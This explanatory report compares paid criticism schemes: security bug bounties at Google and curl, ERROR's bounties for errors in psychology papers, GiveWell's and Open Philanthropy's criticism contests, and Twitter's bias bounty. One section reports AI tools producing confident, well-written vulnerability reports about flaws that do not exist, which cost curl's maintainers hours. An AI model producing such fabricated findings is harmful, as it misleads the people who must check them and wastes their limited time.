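# Paid dissent in charity evaluation, science and software security, compared with AI risk criticism contests

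## What paid dissent is and how to tell whether it changed a decision

Paid dissent is an open offer to pay outsiders who show that an organisation's work or views are wrong. Software companies such as Microsoft and Google pay outsiders to find security holes in their products. A few scientists have borrowed the idea to look for mistakes in published papers. Two organisations that direct charitable money have tried it on their own reasoning: GiveWell, which recommends mostly health programmes in poor countries to donors, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker interested in the risks of artificial intelligence.

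Offers to pay for criticism come in two forms, bounties and contests. A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each fault the organisation accepts, usually with more money for more serious ones. A criticism contest has a deadline, a judging panel and a fixed set of prizes. A bounty can run for a year without paying anyone, but a contest normally pays for the best entries it receives, even if they are weak.

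Organisers hope the criticism they pay for will change decisions. GiveWell (2022) told entrants to its contest that excellent entries could change how it allocated millions of dollars. It is hard to check afterwards whether this happened, because organisations constantly revise their work for many reasons and people use "impact" to mean anything from a polite reply to a cancelled grant.

### Neighbouring practices

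Peer review is the closest practice to paid dissent in science. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from an international committee of medical journal editors, defines it as critical assessment of submitted manuscripts by experts who are usually not on the editorial staff. The journal selects the reviewers, the reviewers keep the manuscript confidential, and the editor need not follow their advice. Elson, Hussey and colleagues argue in *ERЯOR* that peer review was not designed to catch errors and often exposes them only long after they have spread.

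In a commissioned review, an organisation hires a particular expert and owes the fee whatever the expert finds. The equivalent in software security is the penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. Security also has an unpaid counterpart to the bounty, the vulnerability disclosure policy, in which an organisation explains how the public can report a flaw and promises not to take legal action against those who search in good faith. *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), requires federal agencies to publish such a policy but leaves bounties optional.

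A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate conduct to someone who may be able to stop it, typically without an invitation from the people in charge. An honest arithmetic mistake would not normally call for a whistleblower.

Red teaming is a deliberate search for faults in an organisation's own work, by its staff or by people it invites. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) describes individuals and teams who challenge plans, ideas and assumptions so that someone else can make a better-informed decision. The EA Criticism and Red Teaming contest also used the term, but outsiders could enter it for prizes, so this report counts it as a criticism contest. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. GiveWell accepted work that authors had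 already sent to that contest.

### Four designs

Security bug bounties pay people for reporting software flaws that an attacker could exploit, or, in CISA's words, for "valid and impactful findings". The company or project that maintains the software (the supplier) checks the report and repairs the flaw. Some suppliers let anyone take part, as the open-source data transfer project curl did. Others admit only selected researchers, which makes the bounty similar to commissioned review.

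Error bounties apply the same idea to published science. The University of Bern's *ERROR* project pays investigators a base fee to check psychology papers, with the authors' consent, plus a bounty that is larger for more serious errors. Because ERROR chooses both the papers and the investigators and pays a base fee, it is strictly a commissioned review with a bounty added. This comparison includes it because of the bounty.

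In autumn 2022, GiveWell ran the Change Our Mind Contest, which invited critiques of its cost-effectiveness analyses. These models estimate how much good a programme does per dollar, as a multiple of the good done by giving people cash. A competitive entry had to imply a change of roughly 10% or more in the estimate for some programme.

In the last design, a funder asks outsiders to criticise its views about AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in its AI Worldviews Contest for essays that could influence its thinking on AI timelines and AI risk.

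AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. For one of the contest's two questions, entrants estimated the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 1 January 2043. The organisers used AGI to mean, roughly, AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes enormous harm, up to human extinction. Entrants who preferred this subject could estimate the probability that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of an AGI system and suffers an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or permanent ruin.

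Nobody could check either kind of estimate before the judges had to choose winners in 2023. By 2043 people will be able to see whether AGI has arrived, although they may still disagree about whether a given system counts. The catastrophe estimate is harder to check, because there will be only one outcome, and it cannot show whether the right probability was a tenth or a half.

### Five features for comparing them

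This report compares the cases on five features: what the critics attack, how a criticism is tested, who judges it, what triggers payment, and whether the judge can act on the finding.

| Design | What critics attack | Test of a criticism | Judge | What triggers payment | Can the judge act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security bug bounty | Software | Someone reproduces the flaw | The supplier's staff, often with help from an outside platform | A valid flaw with real consequences | Yes: the supplier writes and releases the fix |
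| Error bounty (ERROR) | A published paper, with its data and code | Checks of the code, the statistics and the citations against the text | ERROR's staff | A base fee for the check, plus a bonus that grows with the severity of the error | No: ERROR recommends a response |
| Change Our Mind Contest | A cost-effectiveness analysis | Recalculation, plus judgement about the evidence | GiveWell researchers | Rank among the entries; $500 each for up to 50 others that meet the requirements | Largely: GiveWell controls both the model and its funding recommendations |
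| AI Worldviews Contest | Staff beliefs about AI timelines and AI risk | None outside the panel: the judges ask whether an essay changed or clarified their thinking | An anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy staff | Rank among the entries | Outsiders cannot tell |

The way criticism is judged affects what a programme can pay for, and the payments affect which faults critics look for. The psychologist Ruben Arslan, who helps to lead ERROR, also set up a bounty on his own papers. His *Bug Bounty Program* offers €400 for a coding error that changes the main conclusion in a paper's abstract, €50 for one that changes a number in the manuscript but no conclusion, and a beer for an omitted citation. He concedes that an omitted citation can be a serious fault, but he keeps the reward low partly because the two sides could argue about it endlessly, whereas they can check whether a coding error changes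 a number. A price list like this steers critics towards faults that can be settled. The AI Worldviews Contest had no such faults to put a price on, so the judges gave two thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs. That criterion rewards persuasive essays even if their arguments are wrong.

Before anyone acts on a batch of submissions, somebody has to sort them into valid, invalid and duplicate, a step that security teams call triage. The person who judges the submissions may have no power to act on them. The person or body that does is the decision owner, and how separate the two roles are varies a great deal. A software supplier usually holds both. ERROR's supervisors, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, evaluate the investigator's report, let the authors answer it, and recommend anything from a minor correction to a retraction. The authors promise in advance to take appropriate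 action, but ERROR cannot take it for them. GiveWell scheduled its contest so that researchers could read every entry before a large round of funding decisions in late 2022 and early 2023. Open Philanthropy hid the names of its judges so that entrants would not write for one person's beliefs. This was a sensible precaution, but it also kept outsiders from seeing whether any judge controlled a grant. Open Philanthropy's announcement tied no particular grant or policy to the result.

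### Reply, revision, decision

An organisation can respond to a criticism at three levels. A reply is a public answer. A revision changes a text, a number or a line of code. A decision changes a grant, a ranking, a release or a policy. One can happen without the others. For example, GiveWell promised a full reply to its top entries but did not promise to adopt any of them, and a supplier can fix a flaw without writing to the person who found it.

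A documented change is a revision or decision on public record that an outsider can trace to a particular criticism. Four questions help with the tracing, which is the difficult part.

- Does the organisation credit the critic? CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that it wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, recommends naming the researcher when a supplier publishes a flaw, provided the researcher agrees. Some critics prefer to stay anonymous, so a missing name proves little, but the organisation can still say that an outside report prompted the change.
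- Did the change follow the criticism? Dates can rule a claim out. They cannot establish one.
- Had the organisation already planned the change? Several entrants to GiveWell's contest objected to the way it calculated deaths in its model of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. GiveWell answered that it had known about a problem in that calculation for some time and had built a corrected version months earlier, which it had not yet published. Publication after the contest would satisfy the test of dates and fail this one. At most the critics hurried it along, and GiveWell did acknowledge that complaints about a known problem help it to set priorities.
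- Did other evidence arrive at the same time? Two other entrants urged GiveWell to revise its cost figures for in-line chlorination, a method of treating water as it flows through a supply system. GiveWell agreed that the figures were very rough and said that it expected to learn more over time. If the figures later moved, the entrants and the new cost data would both have a claim, and nobody outside could divide the credit.

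Passing all four tests doesn't prove that the critic caused a change, because nobody can rerun the year without the critic. The tests mostly help rule out weak claims.

### Hard cases

A released software patch can be clear evidence that a critic changed a decision. Changing the code is a revision, releasing the new version is a decision, and the release notes can credit the reporter. CISA's 2026 guide warns against "silent fixes", where a supplier repairs a flaw but leaves it out of the release notes, so far fewer users install the repair. A silent fix does not count as a documented change because no public record connects the revision and release to a critic. Any tally of documented changes is therefore likely to miss some real ones.

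If a journal prints a correction and nobody cites it, that is still a revision, and a documented one if the notice names the critic. Whether it changes a decision depends on people who may never see it, and Arslan observes that science lacks a good mechanism for correcting later papers that relied on a claim now known to be false. Sometimes even a famous error leaves the argument unchanged. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that was influential in European debates about austerity. Three years later a doctoral student, Thomas Herndon, found that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries the economists had meant to cover. They admitted the errors but maintained that their overall conclusion was sound. Herndon was doing a class assignment, so this was dissent without pay, but it shows how a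 revision differs from a decision, because the economists could correct their calculation while only governments could change their budgets.

An estimate can also fall by 10% without changing any grant. Miranda Kaplan of GiveWell wrote under GiveWell's *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* (2022) that the organisation then looked for programmes at least 10 times as cost-effective as unconditional cash transfers. A 10% cut would bring a programme estimated at 14 times cash down to 12.6, still above the bar. Such a cut pushes a programme below 10 only if it started between 10 and about 11.1 (10 divided by 0.9). Kaplan added that even a programme just under the bar might keep its funding, for reasons such as the strength of the organisation that runs it. A cut that leaves every grant unchanged therefore counts only as a revision.

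Funders also decide how much each programme gets, and an estimate can change those shares without adding or dropping a programme. When GiveWell named its winners, it expected some resources to move between programmes but probably no change to its list of recommended charities. A change in the size of a grant also counts as a decision if someone can document it, but GiveWell's expectation of such changes is not yet a revision or a decision.

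Mistaken criticism is the oddest case, because it can still lead to a useful revision. Some of GiveWell's entrants proposed changes that closely resembled what it was already doing. They had missed this because a calculation was in a separate spreadsheet, or because a parameter's name did not make its purpose clear. If GiveWell then relabels the parameter and credits the entrant, that is a documented revision of the text, even though the estimate doesn't change. An explanation of the misunderstanding is only a reply, and so is GiveWell's statement that it hoped to improve its clarity, until the improved page appears.

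### Why prizes and entries are poor measures

Prize money is a very poor measure of dissent's effect. Open Philanthropy set its six prizes before it had read the essays, so the total would have been the same whether the winners reversed the panel's views or barely changed them. Bounty payments are more informative because they follow accepted faults, but a year without payments could mean that the software is sound or that nobody looked for faults.

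The number of entries depends heavily on the terms of the offer. GiveWell's $500 prizes gave people a reason to enter even if they had no hope of winning. That may well be good policy, but it inflates the count. CISA warned in its 2020 directive that paying for reports may bring in more of them, including more poor ones. For its own unpaid disclosure policies, the agency therefore asks for separate figures on reports received, valid reports, valid reports still open, and typical repair time.

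## Security bug bounties and faults that can be reproduced

Bug bounties have left better records than the other three designs. Companies know what they paid and what they got for it, researchers have analysed several sets of those records, and anyone can look up a released patch. The records also cover a period in which AI tools made reports much easier to write, and the quality of those reports went from poor to good.

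### From report to patch

A company first sets the scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. Google runs separate programmes for Chrome, Android, open-source software and other areas, each with a table of maximum rewards. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), mostly Google researchers, describe the system in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, a study of Google's own records. Google paid 632 bug hunters from 68 countries in 2023.

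The company also promises not to sue hunters who keep to its rules. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, cite a survey of 1,698 leading hunters conducted by HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations. Nearly a quarter had held back a report for fear of liability because the company concerned had no disclosure policy.

The hunter then sends a private report, ideally with a reproducer, a script or set of instructions that triggers the flaw. At Google, security engineers triage each report by grading its quality, severity and impact, and pass any real issues to the team that owns the product. Most reports lead to no product bug, while a few lead to several.

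If the report looks plausible, staff try to reproduce the flaw themselves. In September 2026, for example, Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported to the curl project that a malicious server could, in rare conditions, run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The report came with a packaged environment in which the curl team could watch the attack work, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours, according to Daniel Stenberg, who has led curl for almost thirty years.

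Next the team assigns one of four severity levels. It rated Tong's flaw high but not critical, because an attack depended on an upload of about the right size and on a memory layout that varies between systems. A crash was more likely. Many organisations use a standard formula called CVSS for this step, but curl's maintainers refuse to because they don't think they can score flaws well that way.

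The company then pays. Google's table gives only the maximum, and reviewers adjust the amount for the quality of the report and the difficulty of the attack. curl had stopped paying by the time of Tong's report, but the other steps were the same as under its bounty. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would bring its next release forward because of this one report and would keep the details secret until the fix was out.

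On release day, curl publishes an advisory for each vulnerability, with its number in the public CVE catalogue, the affected versions and a link to the original report. This gives outsiders nearly everything they need to identify a documented change, including who reported the flaw, when, and which release fixed it. They still can't tell whether someone else would have reported the same flaw a month later, though Stenberg thinks that would have happened for many flaws.

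### What a reproducer settles

Reproducing a flaw settles most disputes because it makes the bug hunter's reputation irrelevant. Whoever sent the script, the supplier's engineers can run it on their own machines and see whether it triggers the flaw, even if the supplier dislikes the finding. ERROR, the bounty for errors in published papers, borrowed the bug bounty design partly for faults that people can check in a similar way.

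A reproducer can be wrong. A script may crash because of a mistake in the hunter's test code rather than in the product, so someone still has to read it and decide what it proves. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of open-source bug reporting, found that maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers and 5.1% of others.

Two sides can agree that a fault is reproducible and still disagree about whether it is a security flaw. In March 2022 a hunter showed that a server could trap curl in an endless loop by closing a connection mid-message. Nobody disputed this, but Stenberg pointed out that a server can always stall a transfer forever by sending data too slowly, so the bug seriously affected only applications that already allowed endless transfers. He classed it as an ordinary bug and fixed it. The hunter, who stood to earn a reward if it was a vulnerability, disagreed with that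 classification.

Severity causes similar arguments. In November 2026 curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the 45 identified a real problem of some kind, but that his team accepted only five as vulnerabilities and downgraded the one that Anthropic had rated medium. The two sides mostly agreed about what the code did but disagreed about whether it could hurt anyone. curl had recently tightened its criteria for the lowest severity level, so some of the rejected findings might have been accepted a year earlier.

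Two hunters can find the same flaw independently, and a bounty normally pays only the first, so the second may go unpaid for weeks of good work. Sridhar and Ng note that slow repairs make such duplicates more likely, because others can still find a flaw until the supplier fixes it. Google's Chrome team partly addressed the problem in 2014 by letting hunters report a flaw first and send a working exploit later. Willis (2014) announced the change on the Chromium Blog and said it would let hunters claim a flaw sooner and so lower the risk of a duplicate.

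The supplier decides all these questions about its own product, and it has an interest in calling flaws minor. curl limits this power by publishing reports after it has dealt with them, including most of those it rejects. The CVE catalogue also has an appeals process, so if curl refuses to give a genuine vulnerability a number, another body can assign one. Stenberg says this is why his team cannot simply ignore minor flaws.

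### When a bounty pays for itself

A hunter with a possible flaw will report it if the expected reward exceeds the cost of writing it up. With q for the chance of acceptance, R for the reward and c for the cost of reporting, the condition is:

qR > c

The owner of the software pays for triage on every report, but gains only from the valid ones. Let p be the share of reports that are valid and new, V the value of a valid report to the owner, and t the cost of triage per report. An average report brings in p(V − R) and costs t, so the owner gains when:

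p(V − R) > t

Suppose a valid report is worth $5,000 (V), the reward is $1,000 and triage costs $300 per report. The programme gains money only if the share of reports that are valid (p) exceeds 300/4,000, or 7.5%. It gains an average of $300 per report if p is 15% and loses $100 if p is 5%. V is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, since it depends on attacks that nobody saw because the repair prevented them.

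A hunter can profit from sending a report that loses the owner money. If an AI tool cuts the cost of a report to $20, a hunter profits from any report with more than a 2% chance of acceptance. A report with a 5% chance earns the hunter $30 and loses the owner $100 on average. Doubling the reward to $2,000 widens the range of chances at which the hunter profits and the owner loses, because hunters now profit at anything above 1% while the owner needs 10% to break even. The higher reward helps only if it attracts hunters who send better reports.

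A refundable entry fee could close the gap. In the same example, if hunters paid $60 per report and got it back on acceptance, they would need about a 7.5% chance of acceptance to break even, the same as the owner. People have often suggested such a fee to Stenberg, who objects that international payments and chargebacks would make more work and that a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings.

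Other filters have a similar drawback. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) models platforms' anti-spam rules and argues that they also drive away good hunters, whom owners cannot easily win back with larger rewards. That conclusion relies on Sridhar and Ng's finding that hunters respond weakly to pay, which may not be true of the best hunters.

### How hunters respond to money

The first detailed study of bounties, *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), examined three years of records for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome's programme cost about $580,000 and paid 501 bounties, or roughly $1,160 each. Firefox's cost about $570,000 and paid 190, or $3,000 each. Bounty hunters reported 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

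Finifter and colleagues judged both programmes cheaper than hiring full-time security researchers. Chrome's programme cost less per bug than Firefox's. Chrome combined modest typical payments with a chance of a very large one, while Firefox paid a fixed amount. This may explain the difference in cost, but the browsers also differed in architecture, and two programmes are too few to separate the causes. Most people who earned a reward in either programme had received only one, so few people were making a living from it.

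*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery* (2023), also based on Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome) and Firefox, found significant differences between the flaws that outside hunters, internal teams and attackers discover. Hunters therefore add to what staff would have found anyway, which makes their low cost matter more. The differences also suggest that hunters spend some of their effort on flaws that attackers would not use, and the study recommends rewards that steer them towards flaws that attackers would use.

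In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart and colleagues (2016) compared 35 public programmes on HackerOne. They found that each new programme drew submissions away from existing ones, especially if it paid well. They also concluded that a company does better with a large and varied crowd of hunters than with a few favourites, because different people notice different flaws.

Sridhar and Ng doubted the finding about new programmes because the success of existing programmes might lead companies to join HackerOne, which would make cause and effect hard to separate. Their study used more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programmes from August 2014 to January 2020. They tried to address the problem by using news of data breaches to predict when companies would join, and found no clear effect of new programmes on old ones. However, their sample contained only programmes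 that had started as private, and these may have more loyal hunters than the public programmes Maillart and colleagues studied.

Their main result was an estimate that a 10% rise in bounties would bring the median programme only 1% to 2% more valid reports, an elasticity of supply between 0.1 and 0.2. They concluded that hunters work largely for experience, reputation or the public good, which is encouraging for companies with little money. The conclusion is also convenient for HackerOne, where Ng worked.

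Sridhar and Ng acknowledge that they probably underestimated the response to price, because they could not measure how severe each flaw was. HackerOne's managers had told them that newcomers cared little about price while the best hunters cared more. Wang and colleagues later studied a similar question at Google, which in July 2024 raised the top reward in its main programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the least sensitive products stayed the same, as did those in two other Google programmes. The study compared the 18 months before the rise with the six months after it, using 957 vulnerabilities from the main programme and 367 from the other two.

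Total vulnerabilities rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, but that rise was not linked to the new rewards in the stricter statistical tests. The effects were clearer for the best reports and the most sensitive products. Exceptionally good reports rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7, an increase of 211%, while the average payment for them rose by 157%, for an elasticity of 1.34. The evidence that pay caused an increase was strongest for flaws in Google's most sensitive products, which rose by three a month. For all flaws rated high or critical, the elasticity was only 0.24, close to Sridhar and Ng's figure.

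The numbers are small, with about 28 exceptional reports in six months, and the 95% confidence interval for the elasticity of 1.34 runs from 0.36 to 5.39. Still, the pattern fits what HackerOne's managers had said. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a few were unusually productive, and existing hunters turned to harder targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of hunter: professionals, who respond to price, and incidental hunters, who come across a flaw and report it as long as the reward covers their trouble.

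Companies have long tried to appeal to motives other than money. A member of the team that launched Chrome's bounty in 2010 told the security company Duo, for its oral history of bounties, that Google knew hackers had strong non-monetary motives and designed the bounty with those motives in mind. The 2014 changes to Chrome's bounty included a place in Google's public hall of fame.

### curl's bounty and the flood of AI reports

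curl's bounty began in April 2019. Sponsors' donations funded it at first, and later the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that raises money from large companies, took over the payments. curl's security team kept the sole right to decide what counted as a vulnerability. When the programme closed at the end of January 2026 it had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, about $1,150 for each.

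Since the fund paid the rewards, closing the programme saved curl little or no prize money. The programme's main burden on curl was the work of triaging reports. In the worked example, an owner who pays no reward still needs more than 6% of reports to be valid (300/5,000) to come out ahead, so a programme with 5% valid reports loses whether or not the owner pays rewards. Ending payment could only help if it changed who sent reports.

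The share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities fell sharply in 2025 and then recovered.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Did curl's bounty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2022 | 129 | 17 (13%) | Yes |
| Start of the bounty to about the end of 2023 | 415 | 64 (15%) | Yes |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% | Yes |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | No |
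| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | No |

About two thirds of the 415 early reports described neither a vulnerability nor an ordinary bug, but the team could usually dismiss them quickly. AI-written reports took longer. In December 2023 a user with a decent record on HackerOne reported a nonexistent memory flaw in curl, in good English and with a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times, found nothing, and spent part of the day asking questions that drew confused answers before he closed the report. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of the problem, argues more generally that triage staff can no longer rely on good writing as a sign of careful analysis.

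By July 2025 about a fifth of curl's submissions were obvious "AI slop", or low-quality machine-written material. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupied three or four members of a seven-person team for between half an hour and three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Most of the team had other jobs and might have only three hours a week for curl. HackerOne lowered the reputation of people who sent bad reports, but they could open new accounts.

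Obvious slop accounts for only part of the fall in the valid share. If curl had discarded that whole fifth unread, the share would have risen from 5% to just over 6%. Stenberg suspected that AI had also misled many of the other reporters, in ways that were harder to see. He also wondered whether hunters had already found the easy flaws. Sridhar and Ng had similarly found that older programmes on HackerOne received noticeably fewer valid reports than younger ones.

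curl's notice of closure, as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. The volume of reports dropped. In a weekly email of 12 February 2026, Stenberg declined to draw a conclusion, because the drop might have come from the change of site, and because some slop had already reached the new inbox.

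GitHub was a poor replacement, partly because the team could not publish invalid reports there or discuss a report privately among themselves. In late February Stenberg announced in *curl security moves again* that curl would return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

The reports that followed were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop had stopped being a problem, that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that the share of valid reports was back to 15% or 16%. Nearly every report now showed signs of AI help. AI use has grown more slowly elsewhere. *Copilot or Culprit?* puts AI involvement in open-source bug reports of all kinds at 0.7% in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

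Good reports created a different problem, because each real flaw needs a patch, an investigation of when it entered the code and a public advisory. In *The pressure*, Stenberg described spending almost all his working time on this as reports rose above one a day. The break-even formula considers each report separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that a programme can gain from every report and still receive more than its staff can handle.

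curl therefore stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026. Maintainers rested and returned to ordinary development, and Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, although he could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited. From 26 October curl required hunters to report low and medium flaws in public, so that more people could help to assess them. That gives attackers a slightly earlier look at minor flaws, a risk the team accepted because it was struggling to keep up.

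By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as in the almost seven years of its bounty. Most were less serious. Stenberg complained that AI tools now find odd combinations of options that no real application would use. The average value of a valid report has therefore probably fallen.

### Was money the motive?

curl's history is sometimes read as evidence that paying for reports attracts junk and that good hunters will work for nothing. It supports only part of this.

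The drop in reports in February 2026 fits the idea that money attracted some of the junk, but the change of site happened at the same time. HackerOne also compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that the number of reports they received had stayed flat or declined slightly while curl's rose steeply. If rewards alone had caused the increase, those projects should have seen one too. Stenberg still suspects that money was a large part of the explanation, and says he does not know why curl suffered more than others.

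The improvement in March is even harder to attribute to ending payments. Stenberg asked other maintainers on social media whether they were seeing it too, and people from more than 20 projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, said they were. He called the poll unscientific, but those projects had not all ended a bounty in January. When someone asked what curl had done to raise the quality, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

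Better tools also explain how unpaid reports could become so common. In the hunter's condition, reducing the effort of reporting has the same effect as raising the reward. Someone who would once have needed a week to find and prove a flaw may now need an afternoon, and credit in a public advisory may be enough reward for an afternoon's work.

Curl did not pay the people who reported to it in 2026, but some had employers who did. Engineers at Aisle, which builds AI security tools, found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person ever had. Tong worked for Anthropic. Both companies presumably gain publicity and a demanding test for their products.

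Nobody has run a fair test, which would need two similar projects with access to the same tools, only one of which pays. The best evidence on pay is still Google's, from 2024, before AI tools had much effect on the market. It suggests that money brings in more of the difficult findings and has much less effect on the rest. curl's experience also shows that a reward open to everyone creates too much work once a plausible report takes almost no effort to write, because the team has to check every claim by hand.

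### Twitter's bounty for algorithmic bias

In 2021 Twitter tried a bounty on a fault that is harder to define than a software flaw. Twitter's cropping algorithm selected which part of a photograph to show in a preview by predicting where people would look first. In autumn 2020 users had posted examples in which it seemed to select white faces over Black ones.

Twitter's own researchers then tested it. In May 2021 Rumman Chowdhury, who led the company's machine-learning ethics team, reported a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and one of 8% in favour of women over men. She also announced that Twitter's phone apps now showed photographs of standard proportions in full, a change the company had begun testing in March.

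The bounty opened on 30 July. Twitter released the algorithm's code, gave entrants about a week to demonstrate harms, and offered prizes totalling $7,000. It was a criticism contest, although it was called a bounty. Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student in Switzerland, won the first prize of $3,500. He generated artificial faces, altered them step by step, and showed that the algorithm tended to score a face higher when he made it slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned or more feminine.

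Anyone with the code could repeat that test, as with a software flaw. Repeating it could not show how much the preference mattered, so Twitter gave the judges a rubric. They scored each entry on the kind of harm, how severe it would be, how many people it would affect and how likely it was. With the rubric, judges weighed the same things for every entry, and entrants knew what they would be judged on. But Twitter had to choose how many points each kind of harm deserved, and no experiment could show that it had chosen correctly.

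Twitter had largely dropped the automatic crop in its phone apps more than two months before the bounty opened, so the entries cannot have caused that decision. The complaints that led Twitter to investigate came from unpaid users.

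## Error bounties for published science

A reader with a paper's data and code can rerun the analysis and check whether the numbers match, much as an engineer reproduces a software flaw. Few scientists do this with other people's papers because it is slow and brings them little reward. Since 2018, a handful of researchers have tried paying people to do it.

### Arslan's bounty on his own papers

Ruben Arslan expected people to find mistakes when he announced his bounty in October 2018. His first published paper had needed a correction for a typo in its title, and he could name only one paper he had not yet had to correct. Arslan (2018) wrote that a co-author had independently redone some of that paper's central analyses, but that this was probably a coincidence.

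He had already asked for criticism without paying, through an anonymous web form, and had received only one submission, though a good one. He then set aside €2,500, half of his fellowship money from Wikimedia Germany and the Stifterverband, a German association that funds research. One person could claim at most €760, and the offer mainly covered his future first-author papers. The second person to report an error would get only a beer.

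Most of the larger sums on Arslan's price list are for coding errors, but he also offers €100 for a better statistical method that leads to a different conclusion. Such a claim is harder to settle, because two competent statisticians can run the same code, get the same number and still disagree about which model suits the data. Arslan promised to pay within two months or explain why a report was not a bug, so he judges claims against his own work. Alexander Max Bauer, who offers a similar bounty on his own work, follows rules from the researchers Gilad Feldman and Stuart Ritchie and pays only for objective errors, "not matters of opinion or interpretation".

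Arslan pays more for errors in preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has accepted them. He can correct a preprint himself in an afternoon, but he needs his co-authors and the journal to correct a published paper.

### How ERROR chooses and pays

Arslan runs ERROR with Malte Elson and Ian Hussey of the University of Bern. The university is funding the project with 250,000 Swiss francs from February 2024 to January 2028, and the organisers planned about 100 reviews in that time.

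The staff look for frequently cited psychology papers published in respected journals since January 2015, although they later reviewed at least one from 2014. They then write to the authors for permission. Elson gave two reasons for asking in *The ERROR project* (2025), a letter that the statistician Andrew Gelman published on his blog. Often only the authors have the data and code, and psychologists would be less willing to tolerate a project that inspected them uninvited.

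The need for authors' consent severely limits which papers ERROR can check. By August 2024, according to Nature, authors had agreed to checks of only 17 of the 134 selected papers, or about 13%. Few of the other authors had replied. Some had lost their data, and some said the law prevented them from sharing it. Elson knew of technical ways around the legal problem but did not press the authors to use them.

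Relying on authors' cooperation also makes the sample unrepresentative. ERROR aims partly to estimate how common errors are in the literature, but authors who kept their data, can still run their code and don't mind an inspection are probably more careful than average. If so, the project will underestimate the error rate. Some economics and political science journals require authors to share data and code, so anyone can start checking a paper there without asking for them.

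Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* reports that ERROR pays a reviewer who finds nothing 250 francs, or about $285. The fee can rise to 1,000 francs, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs, with the maximum for a finding that leads ERROR to recommend a retraction. Authors get 250 francs for answering questions and supplying data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

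ERROR's whole budget would allow 2,500 francs for each of 100 reviews. A review that ended with a recommended retraction could cost 3,750 francs (1,000 + 2,500 + 250), while one that found only minor errors would cost much less. ERROR can therefore afford all 100 only if most of the papers hold up fairly well.

A reader of Gelman's blog worried that a researcher could plant mistakes in a paper, tip off a friend and split the bounty. One of ERROR's leaders replied that authors cannot nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. Elson added that the researcher would have to hide an error, wait for the paper to become influential and hope for a few thousand francs, which did not seem worthwhile to him.

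After the authors have replied to a report, a third person, called the recommender, grades the errors. Minor errors have little scope and few implications, and ERROR does not ask for a correction. Moderate errors affect a large share of the results, though probably only slightly, and the core conclusions still hold. Major errors affect a core conclusion. For moderate and major errors, ERROR recommends that the authors ask the journal for a correction. ERROR publishes its report whatever the grade.

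### What the reviewers have found

ERROR has published at least six reports. Four found minor errors, one found moderate errors and one found a major error. None of the six recommended a retraction.

The first, in May 2024, was on a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel about how researchers measure people's ability to stop themselves from acting. Wessel had gone to college with Elson and chose a paper he had written alone, partly so that no former student without a permanent job would share the blame. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack of Stanford University, rechecked a tenth of the studies in Wessel's literature survey. He found a coding mistake in one figure, some studies Wessel had overlooked and some values he had copied wrongly, none of which affected the results.

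Wessel then asked his trainees to recheck every study, and they found more mistakes but also introduced some new ones. He reported the errors to the journal's editor, who decided that they did not warrant a correction, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Wessel also ran a simulation, which estimated a 96% chance that his data still contained at least one error.

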